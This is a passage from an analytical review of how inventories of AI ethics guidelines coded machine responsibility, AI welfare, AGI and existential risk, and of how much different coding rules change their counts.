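Sage, a British accounting software maker, seems to have taken the opposite view. IT News Africa's *Developing AI for Business with Five Core Principles* (2017) reprints the company's "Ethics of Code", which Kriti Sharma, then its vice-president for bots and AI, presented as guide rails for Sage's products and as a challenge to other developers. The second principle is that AI "needs to be held accountable for its actions and decisions, just like humans".

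Taken alone, the sentence makes AI an agent that answers for its conduct, but its context suggests a more modest claim. The heading is "AI must be held to account – and so must users". The reason given is that users start to trust a chatbot after a few exchanges, which is about users' psychology, not the machine's capacities. Sage then warned against technology becoming "too clever to be accountable" and compared it with expert professions, where nobody accepts such behaviour. That sounds like a complaint about systems that nobody can check. Under the third principle, Sage also said that most AI today "has no cognition of what it is saying", and by any ordinary standard a speaker that doesn't understand its words is not to blame for them.

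"Accountable" can mean able to explain a decision, or liable to a penalty for it. Sage probably meant mainly the first, and wrote about its product as if it were an employee. It proposed no penalty for an AI system and no procedure for imposing one.

### A code of conduct that AI must follow

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence adopted ethical guidelines for its members in February 2017. Most of the articles set out ordinary professional duties, such as contributing to humanity, obeying the law, respecting privacy and acting with integrity. The ninth and last article requires AI to abide by the preceding articles in the same way as the organization's members do, if it is to become a member or "quasi-member" of society.

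This goes further than the Sage text. The society put a machine under the same duties as a researcher and made compliance a condition of some kind of social membership, but it did not claim that existing AI could comply. One could also read the article as an instruction to members to build systems that behave as though they followed the code, which would make it a short statement of the aims of machine ethics. Even on that reading, the machine's conduct has to meet the standard.

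The EU expert group's draft treated the subject more fully than any of the other guidelines, but the group later removed this material. In footnotes, the experts explained what they meant by artificial consciousness and defined an artificial moral agent as a system that makes and acts on normative judgements autonomously. They wrote that current systems could not do this, and that a system that could might conflict with keeping humans responsible.

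The experts noted that there is no widely accepted theory of consciousness. They said that artificial consciousness, if possible, could create large amounts of suffering in machines, and that people might have to treat some future systems as having rights. The draft therefore covered machines that people might wrong as well as machines that might bear responsibility.

The final text keeps only the two names, in its footnote on longer-term concerns. The definitions have gone, and so has the suffering.

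### One sentence under "responsibility"

Jobin and colleagues had most of this material. They included documents about robots if the issuer treated AI as part of robotics, and eight of their 84 documents have "robot" or "robotics" in the title. They discussed the moral agency of machines in one sentence under responsibility, reporting disagreement on whether AI should be accountable "in a human-like manner" or humans should always be the only ones ultimately responsible.

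In the preprint, the team cited one document, Sage's, for the first position and six for the second: the EPSRC rules, UNI's principles, the COMEST report, a position paper by the Greens in the European Parliament, an Australian government discussion paper and a report by Britain's Institute of Business Ethics.

The six-to-one ratio is a poor measure of opinion. The single document on one side probably does not support the position the team cited it for. On the other side, UNI took its rule from the British group, so two of the six are one source. Under the Australian paper's accountability principle, the people and organisations behind an algorithm should be identifiable and answerable for its effects. Victims would then know whom to approach, but the principle does not rule out that a machine could be responsible.

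The European Group on Ethics is also missing from the six, although its statement is in the collection and the team cited it often on other points. This is probably because the team named the list of ethical principles as the relevant part of the statement, and the group's remarks on moral responsibility come earlier, in its general reflections. The team noted that it had considered only the recommendations in the COMEST report, so it did not code anything the commission wrote about moral agency in other chapters.

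| Document | Position on machines | What the ETH Zurich team did with it in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC rules (2011) | Tools; humans are the responsible agents | Cited for humans alone being responsible |
| European Parliament report (2017) | Possible electronic personality, for paying damages | Cited on sharing AI's benefits and on trustworthy design, not on responsibility |
| Japanese Society for AI (2017) | AI must follow the society's code | Recorded AI as part of the audience |
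| Sage (2017) | Accountable "just like humans" | Cited for human-like accountability |
| COMEST report (2017) | Responsibility and dignity belong to humans | Cited for both |
| UNI Global Union (2017) | Tools; no responsibility for robots | Cited for humans alone being responsible |
| European Group on Ethics (2018) | Moral responsibility cannot pass to technology | Not cited on this point |
| EU expert group, final text (2019) | Moral agents and consciousness named in a footnote | Not cited on this point |

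The clearest loss is in the coding of the Japanese guidelines. Under responsibility, the team cited them for acting with integrity, for whistleblowing and for the duties of AI developers. Somebody on the team had noticed the article addressed to AI, because a supplementary table gives the intended audience as "self (incl AI)", but the article is reflected nowhere else. All fourteen groups that the team listed under the question "Who?" consist of people or organisations, so coders had no category for a machine that has a duty.

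The count of 60 documents under responsibility does not show this disagreement. Sage's guideline, under which machines answer for their actions, and UNI's, which forbids this, each add one to the total, so both support the finding that issuers converge on responsibility. To its credit, the team reported the conflict in prose and wrote that guidelines rarely define either "responsibility" or "accountability".

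### Control, liability and legal status

In the Harvard inventory, Fjeld and colleagues put UNI's rule about the legal status of tools under "human control of technology". This is reasonable, since the rule requires that legal persons keep control. But the rule also contains claims about what machines are in law and who is responsible for them, and the heading doesn't reflect either.

The map's accountability theme includes a code for liability and legal responsibility, which would have suited the rule at least as well. Fjeld and colleagues used it for provisions that hold individuals or organisations accountable when they are at fault for harm. Under that definition, the party at fault is a person or organisation, not the AI system. A guideline that proposed electronic personality could receive this code only because its general subject was liability, and readers could not tell from the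 code that it differed from the other guidelines.

Hagendorff came closest to giving the subject its own category, with a row for "legislative framework, legal status of AI systems" that applies to ten of the 22 guidelines. Because the row combines two topics, the count doesn't show how many issuers discussed legal status. A guideline that asks parliament for a new law on facial recognition belongs under "legislative framework" even if its issuer had no view on robots as persons. The row also leaves out positions on whether an AI system can deserve blame, because it covers only legal questions.

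He had already removed most of the material by excluding robotics guidelines, and his five-year limit would have ruled out the EPSRC rules anyway. His 22 documents include none of the seven that Jobin and colleagues cited on whether machines or humans are responsible.

In the same sentence that excludes robotics guidelines, he cited Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's book *Machine Ethics* as an example of what he left out. He mentioned research on building ethical principles into the decision routines of autonomous machines as one branch of AI ethics, then set it aside to concentrate on guidelines. It is reasonable for an inventory of guidelines to exclude an academic anthology, and the ETH Zurich team also excluded books and academic articles. As a result, these inventories could count the ideas of the researchers who had thought most about artificial moral agents only if an institution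 put those ideas into a guideline.

Hagendorff warned readers about part of this effect, writing that excluding robot ethics guidelines would leave out issues connected with robotics. His claim that machine consciousness was "omitted from all examined ethical guidelines" is harder to defend, because the EU experts' draft he used still had the footnote on artificial consciousness. A few lines might not meet his requirement of a full paragraph, but that is different from being omitted.

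The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, also in his sample, has a passage on distinguishing moral agents from moral patients. Its drafters complained that industry and policymakers were blurring the distinction by describing machines in human terms.

### The case for holding only humans responsible

The organizations that issued guidelines and the researchers who coded them both treated the moral agency of machines as a question about human responsibility, and there are good arguments for doing so. The oldest is that, on most accounts, a person deserves blame only if they controlled what they did and understood, or should have understood, what was wrong with it. In Moor's terms, only a full ethical agent meets these conditions. A 2017 chatbot met neither, and punishing it would have served no purpose.

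A second argument is about incentives and would apply even to a robot with a rich inner life. Bryson, with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued in 2017 that legal personality for robots would invite abuse. A company could put its riskiest activities in the name of a machine with few assets, and victims would win their cases but collect nothing.

Ulgen, in *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI*, argues that AI has causal agency, in that it makes things happen, but no legal agency. It can therefore break the link between an injury and someone who must answer for it. Ulgen proposes that a human should be responsible at every stage, from design through development to deployment. The more opaque the system, the more this matters, because nobody may be able to work out afterwards why it acted as it did.

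### The responsibility gap

The main objection, which rests on the same facts, is the philosopher Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers cannot predict what they will do after learning and their operators cannot control it in detail, so no human meets the usual conditions for blame. If it is unfair to blame a machine because it lacked understanding, it is also unfair to blame an engineer who lacked control.

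Under the responsibility principle of the final Montréal Declaration of 2018, only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations. A later clause adds that if a reliable system causes harm while being used as intended, it is not reasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. Together, these clauses imply that nobody is to blame for some harms. That may be right, as it is for earthquakes, but it is unexpected in a principle about responsibility.

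Requiring that a human always be held responsible can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The safety driver in a self-driving car is a typical case. The requirement protects such operators only if it also specifies which human is responsible and why. COMEST's idea of shared responsibility partly addresses this problem, but sharing can leave each party with so little responsibility that none of them changes its behaviour.

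In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a position between the two by separating accountability from responsibility. In their view, a machine could be the source of a morally bad action, and people could correct, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it had intentions or deserved punishment. They compared this to how people treat animals, since a search dog can do good without being praiseworthy as a person is. This distinction gives Sage's sentence a coherent meaning, whether or not Sage intended it. It would also be a reason to separate "accountable" and "responsible", which the ETH Zurich inventory puts in one category.

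The gap is less serious for compensation than for blame. Many legal systems already impose strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every precaution. Legislators could extend that to learning machines without deciding whether anyone is at fault. The humans-only rule therefore works well enough for the purpose most issuers had in mind, but it is weaker as a statement about moral agency. The British group and UNI described robots as tools without naming any ability that would make a future machine something else, so their rule would stay the same however machines changed.

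### Who can be wronged?

All of this concerns what machines might owe to people. The guidelines contain much less about whether anyone might owe something to a machine, and readers often have to infer even that from wording about other beings.

Jobin and colleagues recorded whom AI should benefit according to each guideline. In the preprint, they cited sixteen documents for human beneficiaries, described as everyone, humanity, society or as many people as possible. They cited four for the planet or the environment and one, the Montréal Declaration, for "all sentient creatures".

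The phrase comes from the draft that the Université de Montréal presented in November 2017, which is also the date in the team's table. The final version has "all sentient beings". Sentience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, so the principle covers dogs and hens. It would also cover a machine that could feel, but the drafters did not say that any machine could.

The inventories can only count such a passage under another category. The ETH Zurich team placed it under beneficence, which is mostly about benefits to people. Hagendorff's closest row combines the common good, sustainability and well-being, and 16 of his 22 guidelines have an entry in it. That row doesn't distinguish a guideline that asks for AI to serve the welfare of animals from one that promises economic prosperity.

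Andrea Owe and Seth Baum examined this neglect in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). They searched academic research, statements of principles and selected projects for attention to animals, ecosystems and AI systems themselves, and found it limited and inconsistent. The main exception was a line of academic research on the moral status of AI, a subject that the organisations writing principles had mostly not discussed at length.

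Owe and Baum defined moral consideration of nonhumans as valuing them for their own sake and not only for what they do for people, so a guideline that merely mentioned nature did not meet their standard. The sustainability counts in older inventories therefore do not show how many guidelines treat nonhumans as moral patients. An issuer can want energy-efficient data centres because electricity is expensive, or because people need a stable climate. Owe and Baum took no position on which nonhumans deserve consideration or how to weigh them against humans.

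Some specialists think it is a mistake to discuss rights for machines at all. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, Gunkel recalls that responses were polarised when he posted a photograph of himself with a sign reading "Robot Rights Now". He describes something like an allergic reaction among researchers and developers busy with practical problems. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had called the idea "a bit of a fairy tale", and Bryson, who helped write the British rules, thought it ridiculous to grant robots rights. Gunkel still wants people to take the idea seriously.

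Bryson's objection is consistent with the 2011 rules. If people build and own robots, they can choose not to build any that would deserve rights. This works only if builders can tell which designs to avoid, and the EU experts' point that there is no accepted theory of consciousness suggests that they can't yet. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, drew the opposite practical conclusion from the same uncertainty, calling in 2021 for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

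### Company policies on AI welfare since 2025

By 2025 the subject had moved from footnotes to the policies of a few AI companies. Anthropic announced a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025. That August it gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, as a last resort. It said it was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status, and justified the step as an easy precaution in case they do. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 discusses the model's possible moral status at length and leaves the question open.

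Other companies chose differently. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that developers should avoid building systems that appear conscious. He saw no evidence that current AI is conscious, but feared that people would believe it was and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructed its models in 2025 to make no confident claims either way about their own consciousness and, if pressed, to call the matter a topic of debate.

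An inventory with a single row for "AI welfare" could list all three companies as addressing it, even though their positions differed. Anthropic accepted small sacrifices for the sake of its models, Suleyman wanted to prevent the question from arising, and OpenAI regulated only what its models tell users. Lawmakers have returned to the older approach of settling the matter by definition. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood.

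## Reviews that counted these subjects separately

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) had a separate topic for advanced AI in December 2018, six months before Jobin and colleagues released their preprint. It sorted 27 sets of principles under ten topics, including "AGI/ASI", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

### Counting by keyword

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Of their 27 documents, 13 came from academic and non-profit bodies, 4 from governments and 10 from companies. They took the titles of the principles from each document, with enough of the explanation to make them understandable. The collection includes the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter. They took only the general principles from IEEE's second draft, leaving out its chapter on AGI.

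Their method had four steps:

1. They chose keywords for each topic by hand. "Humanity" got eleven, including "dignity" and "common good". AGI/ASI got three: "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence".
2. They looked for related words with word2vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. They measured how close two vectors *a* and *b* are by the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when both point the same way.
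3. They ranked the candidates by closeness, read down the list to the first word with an obviously different meaning, and dropped everything less similar. "Fairness" gained "unfair" in this way. They also added some phrases.
4. They marked a topic as covered if any of its words appeared even once.

This procedure is easier for outsiders to repeat than one researcher's tagging, but its results depend heavily on the choice of keywords. The engineers' invented sentence, about AI that "surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control", contains none of the three AGI keywords but does contain "human control", a safety keyword. It would have counted only as safety unless the team had added a phrase such as "surpasses human intelligence" to the AGI keywords.

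More keywords would not always have helped. Zeng and colleagues gave the example of "self-improvement". In the Asilomar principles, the word refers to a capability of advanced AI that calls for great caution, whereas the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence uses it in its guidelines for something it asks of researchers. A search for the word would have found Asilomar's Principle 22, but it would also have wrongly counted the Japanese guidelines as containing the same warning.

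They found that most of the principles did not cover AGI or superintelligence. They put the results for individual documents in a colour-coded chart and gave no total in the text. The number that did cover the topic must be between 2 and 13 of 27, because the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter both contain a keyword and most documents did not cover it. One document covered all ten topics. The team also compared types of issuer and found, for example, that companies wrote less about privacy and security, but they reported no such difference for AGI. With only four government documents, a difference would have meant little.

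### From a gap in the count to a principle

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu treated the low coverage as a problem to fix. One of their three recommendations was "long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI", so that people could prepare for potential risks. The Beijing principles appeared five months later, with Zeng as the lead drafter, and their principle on long-term planning also asks for "strategic designs". The shared author and wording make it likely that the gap in the 2018 count helped to produce the principle. Fjeld and colleagues then included the Beijing text in their inventory, as did Hagendorff in his, so one of the few passages on AGI that they had to code probably owed something to an earlier inventory.

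The team had no topic for the moral standing of machines, but one paragraph brought together four statements on the subject as examples of what made some issuers unusual. Two were the Montréal draft's concern for "all sentient creatures" and the Japanese society's article on AI that follows its code. In the other two, IEEE's drafters wrote that AI systems should not have rights equal to human rights "for the foreseeable future", and IBM held that its systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". The four statements share hardly any vocabulary, so a keyword count could easily have missed them.

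Zeng and colleagues also recommended moving from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles that consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". Their institute hosted one of the 27 documents, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. A team with these interests was more likely than most to create a row for AGI, much as Hagendorff created one for hidden costs.

### Scoring how much a document says

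A keyword search counts a chapter and a passing mention the same way, but Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, scored them differently. Their collection had by then grown from 88 documents to 112, covering 25 countries. The public sector produced 54 of these, companies 26 and non-governmental organisations 32. They thought that earlier studies had hidden disagreements and omissions by looking for consensus, so they used 25 narrow topics instead of the usual five to ten. One was "artificial general intelligence (AGI) and existential threats".

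The coders scored each document 0 for a topic it did not mention, 1 for a minor mention and 2 for a substantive treatment. A topic scored 2 if it had its own section or principle, or if the document included at least two of the following: a definition, an explanation of why the topic matters, and a recommendation. The coders took length into account, so a single clear sentence could score 2 in a one-page code. They counted a topic only if the relevant keywords appeared or the meaning was unambiguous.

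Two people scored each document separately, and one of the two was the same person every time. The team also spent more than 40 hours discussing differences. These safeguards were stronger than those of Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who had one researcher do the first round of tagging.

AGI and existential threats were among the six least covered topics, along with cultural sensitivity, psychological impacts, misinformation, effects on relationships between people, and relationships between people and robots. The paper charts average scores but doesn't give the percentage of documents that covered each topic, which can't be calculated from the averages. For example, an average of 0.5 across 112 documents could come from brief mentions in 56 documents (50%) or substantive discussions in 28 (25%). The team's data are in a separate dataset, the *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*.

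The scores also do not show what an issuer thought of a subject. Schiff and colleagues reported that most of the documents that discussed AGI or existential threats called them uncertain or unrealistic, and therefore not a current priority. They cited as examples the White House report and a 2018 paper from Austria's council on robotics and AI. The White House passage includes a definition and a recommendation, which appears to be enough for a 2, the same score the OpenAI Charter would earn.

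Putting AGI and existential threats in one topic also combines subjects that some issuers kept apart. That topic would include both the Beijing principles, which mention AGI but not extinction, and Asilomar's Principle 21, which mentions existential risks but not AGI.

The low ranking is still credible, because these problems mostly push the score up. One rule pushed it down, because the team used only the latest version of each document. For IEEE, that was the First Edition, which leaves out the chapter on AGI.

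In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Schiff and colleagues described the neglect of existential risk as a point of consensus among companies, non-governmental organisations and the public sector. Company documents covered an average of 12 topics, compared with 15.5 for non-governmental organisations and 16.6 for the public sector. But company documents were also shorter, averaging 14 pages against 46 and 39 respectively, so they had less space for any unusual subject.

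### When "long-term" includes retraining workers

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. Many came from AlgorithmWatch's directory and from the online collection started by Zeng's team, which by then held 90 documents. The paper was partly a response to Hagendorff, and listed the "lack of discussion on long-term risks", including existential risks, among the points in his review that had motivated it.

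Their 17 principles nevertheless include none on AGI or existential risk. The team added a principle during the work only if more than ten documents cited it and it did not fit an existing category, which is a high threshold for a rare subject. The closest principles are "human-centeredness/alignment", which the team described as a catch-all for human values, and sustainability, which covers the well-being of future generations.

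The long term appears in a separate classification of the dangers that motivated each document. One person assigned all 200 documents to one of three classes:

| Class | Examples given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Discrimination, opaque algorithms, privacy | 47% |
| Both short- and long-term | Job losses, autonomous weapons, environmental sustainability, existential risks | 52% |
| Long-term | Sentient AI, misaligned AGI, superintelligence, existential risks | 1.5% |

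Corrêa and colleagues took the 1.5% (three documents) as evidence that the long-term impacts of AI receive little attention. They suggested that people in AI might think these problems are not real, not urgent, or less urgent than other problems, or might not know about them.

The figure does not support that reading because it is the share of documents *mainly* about long-term problems, and almost any general guideline will also cover privacy or discrimination. Five of the 23 Asilomar principles are on longer-term issues, so the document seems to belong in the middle class. The two classes that include long-term concerns add up to about 53%.

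The 53% figure is no better as a measure of concern about advanced AI, because a government document that wants schools to prepare pupils for automation belongs in the middle class whether or not officials have considered superintelligence. Existential risk is an example in two classes and has no count of its own, so the study shows only that between none and about half of the documents mention it. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the long-term class is about capabilities, and the middle class mixes capabilities with the timing of effects.

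Corrêa and colleagues wrote that academic institutions (66%) and non-profits (33%) think more about the long term. These percentages appear to be shares of the three long-term documents, which would mean two came from academic institutions and one from a non-profit. If so, 8% of the sample's 25 academic documents were long-term.

The difference is larger in the other classes, though it is weak evidence of who worried about AGI. If the remaining percentages work the same way, companies wrote 33% of the short-term documents, or about 31. Roughly 65% of the 48 company documents would then be purely short-term, compared with 47% of the whole sample. About 60% of government documents would fall in the middle class. This fits Schiff and colleagues' finding that governments wrote much more than companies about unemployment, which Corrêa and colleagues counted as partly long-term.

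The team's only principle bearing on moral agency was accountability, which covers developers and organisations. As an example of how definitions differ, they noted that some documents place responsibility on algorithms "themselves", and cited Sage's document. Jobin and colleagues had already cited it for the same view, so the team's sample, though more than twice as large, added no new named example.

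### Keeping the eleven principles

A more detailed list of codes may still lack a separate code for advanced AI. Ryan and Stahl described the advice under nearly every one of Jobin and colleagues' codes, but none of their headings concerns AGI, existential risk or machines as moral agents. They also covered only advice for developers and organisations that use AI, which leaves out what the guidelines' issuers wanted from governments.

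The descriptions show more clearly how Ryan and Stahl coded some passages. Under "common good", they cited the Asilomar principles for the advice that people should develop AI to support the common good. The Asilomar principle with that title is number 23, which is about superintelligence, but they presented it as a duty that applies to any AI product. Under the same code, they cited the OpenAI Charter for protecting humanity from harmful impacts, again without mentioning AGI.

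Ryan and Stahl also leave out the disagreement over whether machines can be held responsible. They cited Sage on diverse teams and accessible products, and the Japanese society on fair and equal use of AI, but their section on accountability gives only the view against machine responsibility, that a legal person must always answer for the harm and nobody may blame the tool. Jobin and colleagues had recorded the disagreement in a sentence. Ryan and Stahl did not try to map every position, but their extension of that review contains less on these subjects than the original.

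### After ChatGPT

Most of these documents predate ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. Even in Corrêa and colleagues' sample, 64.5% date from 2017 to 2019. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety on "the risk of extinction from AI". Bareis and colleagues recount that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, echoed the warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September. After these statements, it was harder for reviewers to treat the subject as marginal.

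Hagendorff's own work also changed. In 2020 he called AGI purely speculative and gave it no row in his table. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024) reviewed 179 documents, mostly research papers, on systems that produce text or images, and grouped the 378 ethical issues it identified into 19 topics. Safety is second in the list, after fairness, and its entry begins with human-level or superhuman AI and its possible catastrophic or existential risks. "Alignment", which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is a separate topic. Hagendorff remained sceptical of parts of the literature and criticised risk scenarios that lacked evidence, but he now included the subject alongside his criticism. None of the 19 topics is specifically about the welfare of AI systems.

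The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT launched in August 2024, has such a category. Slattery's team collected 43 published lists of AI risks, extracted 777 entries and sorted them into seven domains with 23 subdomains. By December 2025 the repository had grown to more than 1,700 entries from 74 lists.

The repository divides existential risk among several subdomains according to how the harm would come about. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers loss of control. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception, that could make large-scale harm possible. Deliberate mass harm, for instance with a weapon designed by AI, falls under malicious use. This division is useful for prevention because the remedies differ. But each subdomain also includes lesser harms, so adding up their counts would not give a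 count for extinction.

The subdomain "AI welfare and rights" keeps the treatment of machines separate from the harm they might do. In the 2024 version, it appeared in one of the 43 lists (2%) and made up less than 1% of the entries. Owe and Baum had found similarly little attention to nonhumans in 2021. Having a category for the subject makes the neglect visible, and the earlier inventories could have shown it by including an empty row.

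### Coding laws by risk

MIT has since applied the same subdomains to governance documents. Its interactive chart shows how many documents have "good coverage" of each risk. Users can filter the results by jurisdiction, issuing authority and legislative status, for example to see only enacted documents, and can select documents that apply mainly to the private sector. The older inventories could not have supported such comparisons because they contained almost no binding rules.

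*Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) asked whether regulation would also neglect the topics that guidelines neglect. Catastrophic risk was one such topic, but California and the EU have since addressed it, which gives coders more material to classify. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. In the EU, companies that sign the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess the danger of losing control over their models if those models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

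However, the same term can mean different things in different documents. The Californian act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. A coder who puts both under "catastrophic" combines thresholds that differ by a factor of more than ten million.

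Covering a subject also does not imply support for it, in a law or in a guideline. The Ohio bill that would declare AI systems nonsentient is directly about AI welfare and rights, so a coder could reasonably give it the highest score for coverage, even though its purpose is to rule out such rights.

### Guidelines, papers and laws

It is tempting to put these results in order of date and read them as growing concern about advanced AI. The reviews counted different things:

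| Review | What it counted | Nearest category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2018 | 27 sets of principles | AGI/ASI | Most did not cover it |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | 112 guidelines and policy strategies | AGI and existential threats | Among the six least covered of 25 topics |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 2024 | 200 guidelines, including a few binding rules | Long-term problems | 1.5% mainly, 52% partly |
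| Hagendorff, 2024 | 179 documents, mostly research papers | Safety, including AGI | Second in a list of 19 topics |
| AI Risk Repository, 2024 | 43 lists of risks | AI welfare and rights | 2% of lists |

The reasons for including a subject varied among these texts. A company's managers approve its guidelines and can leave out anything awkward or far removed from its products. Researchers can build a career on a danger that others have overlooked, and someone compiling a list of risks has good reason to make it complete. Legislators need a majority to support what they include. Existential risk could therefore be common in papers and rare in guidelines in the same year without any change in opinion.

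Corrêa and colleagues came close to mixing the two kinds of evidence. Next to their 1.5%, they reported that about 2% of the 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, were related to safety. The similarity is a coincidence, since the 2% included work on fairness, privacy and interpretability, most of which has nothing to do with the long term.

Establishing a trend would require applying the same coding rules to the same kind of document at two dates, ideally from the same issuers. OpenAI's principles come closer to this than any of the reviews, and they show a decline rather than a rise, with far fewer mentions of AGI in 2026 than in 2018.

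## How much the coding choices changed the counts

To see how a coding rule affects a count, one has to apply different rules to the same documents. Hagendorff's set of 22 guidelines suits this best because it includes all six documents described earlier that have a passage on AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, and because he published a threshold that others can apply.

### Three rules for the same documents

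Suppose a team wants to add a row for "AGI or superintelligence". It could credit a guideline under any of three rules:

- any mention: the issuer names either subject anywhere in the document, including the footnotes;
- a paragraph: the issuer discusses the subject explicitly in at least one paragraph, or mentions it in a text so short that it contains only brief mentions, which is Hagendorff's own rule;
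- a stated principle: one of the issuer's principles, commitments or recommendations is about the subject.

| Document | Any mention | A paragraph | A stated principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report (2016) | Yes | Yes | No |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, draft | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Yes | Yes, as a short text | Yes |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Yes | Yes, as a short text | Yes |
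| Beijing AI Principles (2019) | Yes | Yes, as a short text | Yes |
| EU expert group's draft (2018) | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Montréal Declaration (2018) | No | No | No |
| The other 14 documents | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| **Clear cases** | **6** | **5** | **3** |
| **Clear and doubtful cases** | **7** | **7** | **4** |

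The table leaves 14 documents undecided: the OECD's recommendation, a report on the malicious use of AI, the AI4People framework, four AI Now reports, and the principles of Microsoft, DeepMind, Google, IBM, the Information Technology Industry Council, the Partnership on AI and a research community concerned with fairness in machine learning. Any of them could raise the totals, so the figures are minimums. Hagendorff's statement that the guidelines do not discuss AGI can't settle these cases, because it is wrong for at least five others.

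If only the clear cases are counted, the subject appears in at least 27%, 23% or 14% of the sample, depending on the coding rule. Requiring a stated principle lowers the minimum share from 27% to 14%.

The EU draft is the hardest case. The expert group (AI HLEG) gave longer-term concerns a single paragraph, in which AGI is one of three examples in brackets. The main text has no paragraph about AGI, but there is one in a footnote of about 120 words. The experts worried that an AGI designing its own, more powerful successors might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing guarantees that goals survive the process. Whether the draft has a paragraph about AGI therefore depends on whether a footnote counts as one. The experts also recommended there that research in this area meet safety conditions, but few people would call a line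 in a footnote a stated principle.

The coding of the two IEEE texts is open to doubt for different reasons. The draft's recommendations were only candidates, so they expressed one committee's view and not yet the association's. In the First Edition, the editors thanked that committee but left out its chapter. A generous coder could count the acknowledgement as a mention, and the 108,092-word document could contain a qualifying paragraph elsewhere.

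Hagendorff needed the exception for short texts to code the other issues as well as AGI. He credited the Beijing principles with 13 issues in 766 words, an average of 59 words per issue. The sentences on AGI and superintelligence total 38 words, which is not much less.

A team that coded only the titles of principles would have found even less, with the three clear cases in the last column falling to zero. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) summarises the OpenAI Charter by its four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. None of them contains "AGI", although the Charter is almost entirely about AGI. The titles of the Asilomar and Beijing principles on advanced AI don't contain "AGI" or "superintelligence" either.

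Existential risk needs a separate count, which is much lower. Of the eight documents decided here, only the Asilomar principles and the White House report clearly mention human extinction or existential risk. Only Asilomar states a principle about it, since the White House committee was reporting other people's fears.

### Rarer subjects that got a row

Under Hagendorff's own rule, AGI would have had five documents and ranked nineteenth in a table of 23 rows, above certification (four documents), protection of whistleblowers (three), cultural differences (two) and hidden costs (two). In the October 2019 preprint, Hagendorff had given hidden costs a row for a single document.

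The other two inventories also published rare categories.

| Inventory | A rare category with its own row | Documents | Documents with AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | Hidden costs; cultural differences | 2 of 22 each | At least 5 of 22, under the paragraph rule |
| Jobin and colleagues | Solidarity | 6 of 84 | At least 5 of 84, counting any mention |
| Fjeld and colleagues | Scientific integrity | 2 of 36 | At least 2 of 36, counting only stated principles |

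Rarity alone therefore cannot explain why AGI had no category. The evidence is clearest for Hagendorff's inventory. In the Harvard inventory, the Asilomar and Beijing principles bring the count for AGI level with that for the scientific integrity category, even though the team read only the pages that listed principles. In the ETH Zurich inventory, the known count for AGI is one document lower than the count for the solidarity category, so rarity could be part of the explanation. Rarity could be a large part of why existential risk had no category in any of the three inventories.

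Counting documents also hides how many organisations raised a subject. Both marks for cultural differences in Hagendorff's preprint belong to versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and the row's full name, "cultural differences in the ethically aligned design of AI systems", borrows that title. The marks for hidden costs appear to come from two annual reports by the AI Now Institute. Each of these rows therefore reflects one organisation's concern, whereas the five clear cases for AGI come from five different issuers.

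The missing row also affected comparisons between documents. Hagendorff credited the IEEE draft with 14 issues and the First Edition with 18, so IEEE's score rose even though the editors had dropped the chapter on AGI. Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, cites the score of 18 in calling the First Edition arguably the most comprehensive guideline. It may well be, but the score does not reflect that an earlier version covered AGI, which the First Edition mostly leaves out.

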